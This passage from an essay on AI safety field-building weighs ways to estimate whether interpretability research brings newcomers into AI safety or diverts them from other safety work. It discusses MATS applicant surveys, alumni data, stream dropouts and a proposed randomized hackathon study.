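Programmes could ask applicants to interpretability streams what they would do if those streams did not exist. Someone who would apply to an evaluations stream was probably diverted from other safety work, while someone who would stay at a software company may have entered the field because of interpretability. Applicants often have alternatives. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes interviews with 12 mentors, offers from five of them, and a decision to take an opportunity outside MATS.

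However, applicants have a good reason not to answer honestly. MATS wants people who work on AI safety "for the right reasons", according to its paper *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*. In 2026 it scored how closely each applicant's ranking of the risks from AI matched a reference ranking. Few people would tell such a programme that they had no interest in AI safety apart from interpretability. The question would work better in a survey held after admissions decisions and run by someone with no influence over them.

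Some people would also be asked too late. A mathematician might discover AI safety through interpretability at 20, become worried about AI, and apply to MATS at 23. By then she might accept a place in AI control, so her answer would make it look as if interpretability had diverted her from other safety work, even though it had brought her into the field. MATS already asks applicants how long they have been interested in AI safety. Also asking what they first read about it would help to identify such cases.

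People can misjudge what would have happened otherwise. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78 per cent of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" could mean a chance of 10 per cent or 50. One respondent thought they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was unsure whether the change had been for the better. When MATS analysed a survey of 123 alumni from 2025, it warned that their views of what had helped them were subjective and "not a controlled estimate".

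Better evidence comes from what people do when their first choice disappears. MATS reports that three streams dropped out before or during its summer 2026 selection. Comparing how many of their applicants withdrew with how many applied to streams on other subjects would give a rough idea of how many were attached to one kind of research. Three streams are too few for a precise figure, and an applicant who withdraws may still find AI safety work elsewhere.

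### Following people by first topic

The best way to measure r and s is to follow two groups of newcomers who started at the same time, one in interpretability and one in evaluations. This would also show how long people take to move to other work.

Public records are too patchy to estimate the net effect in retrospect. AI Watch, a public database of people and jobs in AI safety, listed roughly 9,000 positions in 2024. About two thirds had no end date, perhaps in some cases because the person still held the job, so anyone measuring retention would have to guess which of those jobs people still held.

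Following people does not show what they would have done otherwise, though. If more of the interpretability group left AI safety, the subject might have put them off, or it might have attracted people who were less committed from the start. Those less committed people could also be the ones who would not have entered AI safety without interpretability, and the recruitment argument depends on such people. So c could be high even if retention is low.

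To measure c directly, researchers would have to change who encounters interpretability. They could randomly invite some students to an interpretability hackathon and others to one on evaluations, then count how many from each group work on AI safety two years later. A third group with no invitation would show how many would have entered the field anyway. Suppose 5 per cent of those invited to the interpretability hackathon end up in the field, compared with 3 per cent of those invited to the evaluations one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the study would need to invite about 1,500 students to each hackathon, though only a fraction would attend. The experiment would measure the effect of one weekend, and could miss the effect of earlier exposure, such as an article read at school that made a student curious about neural networks for years.
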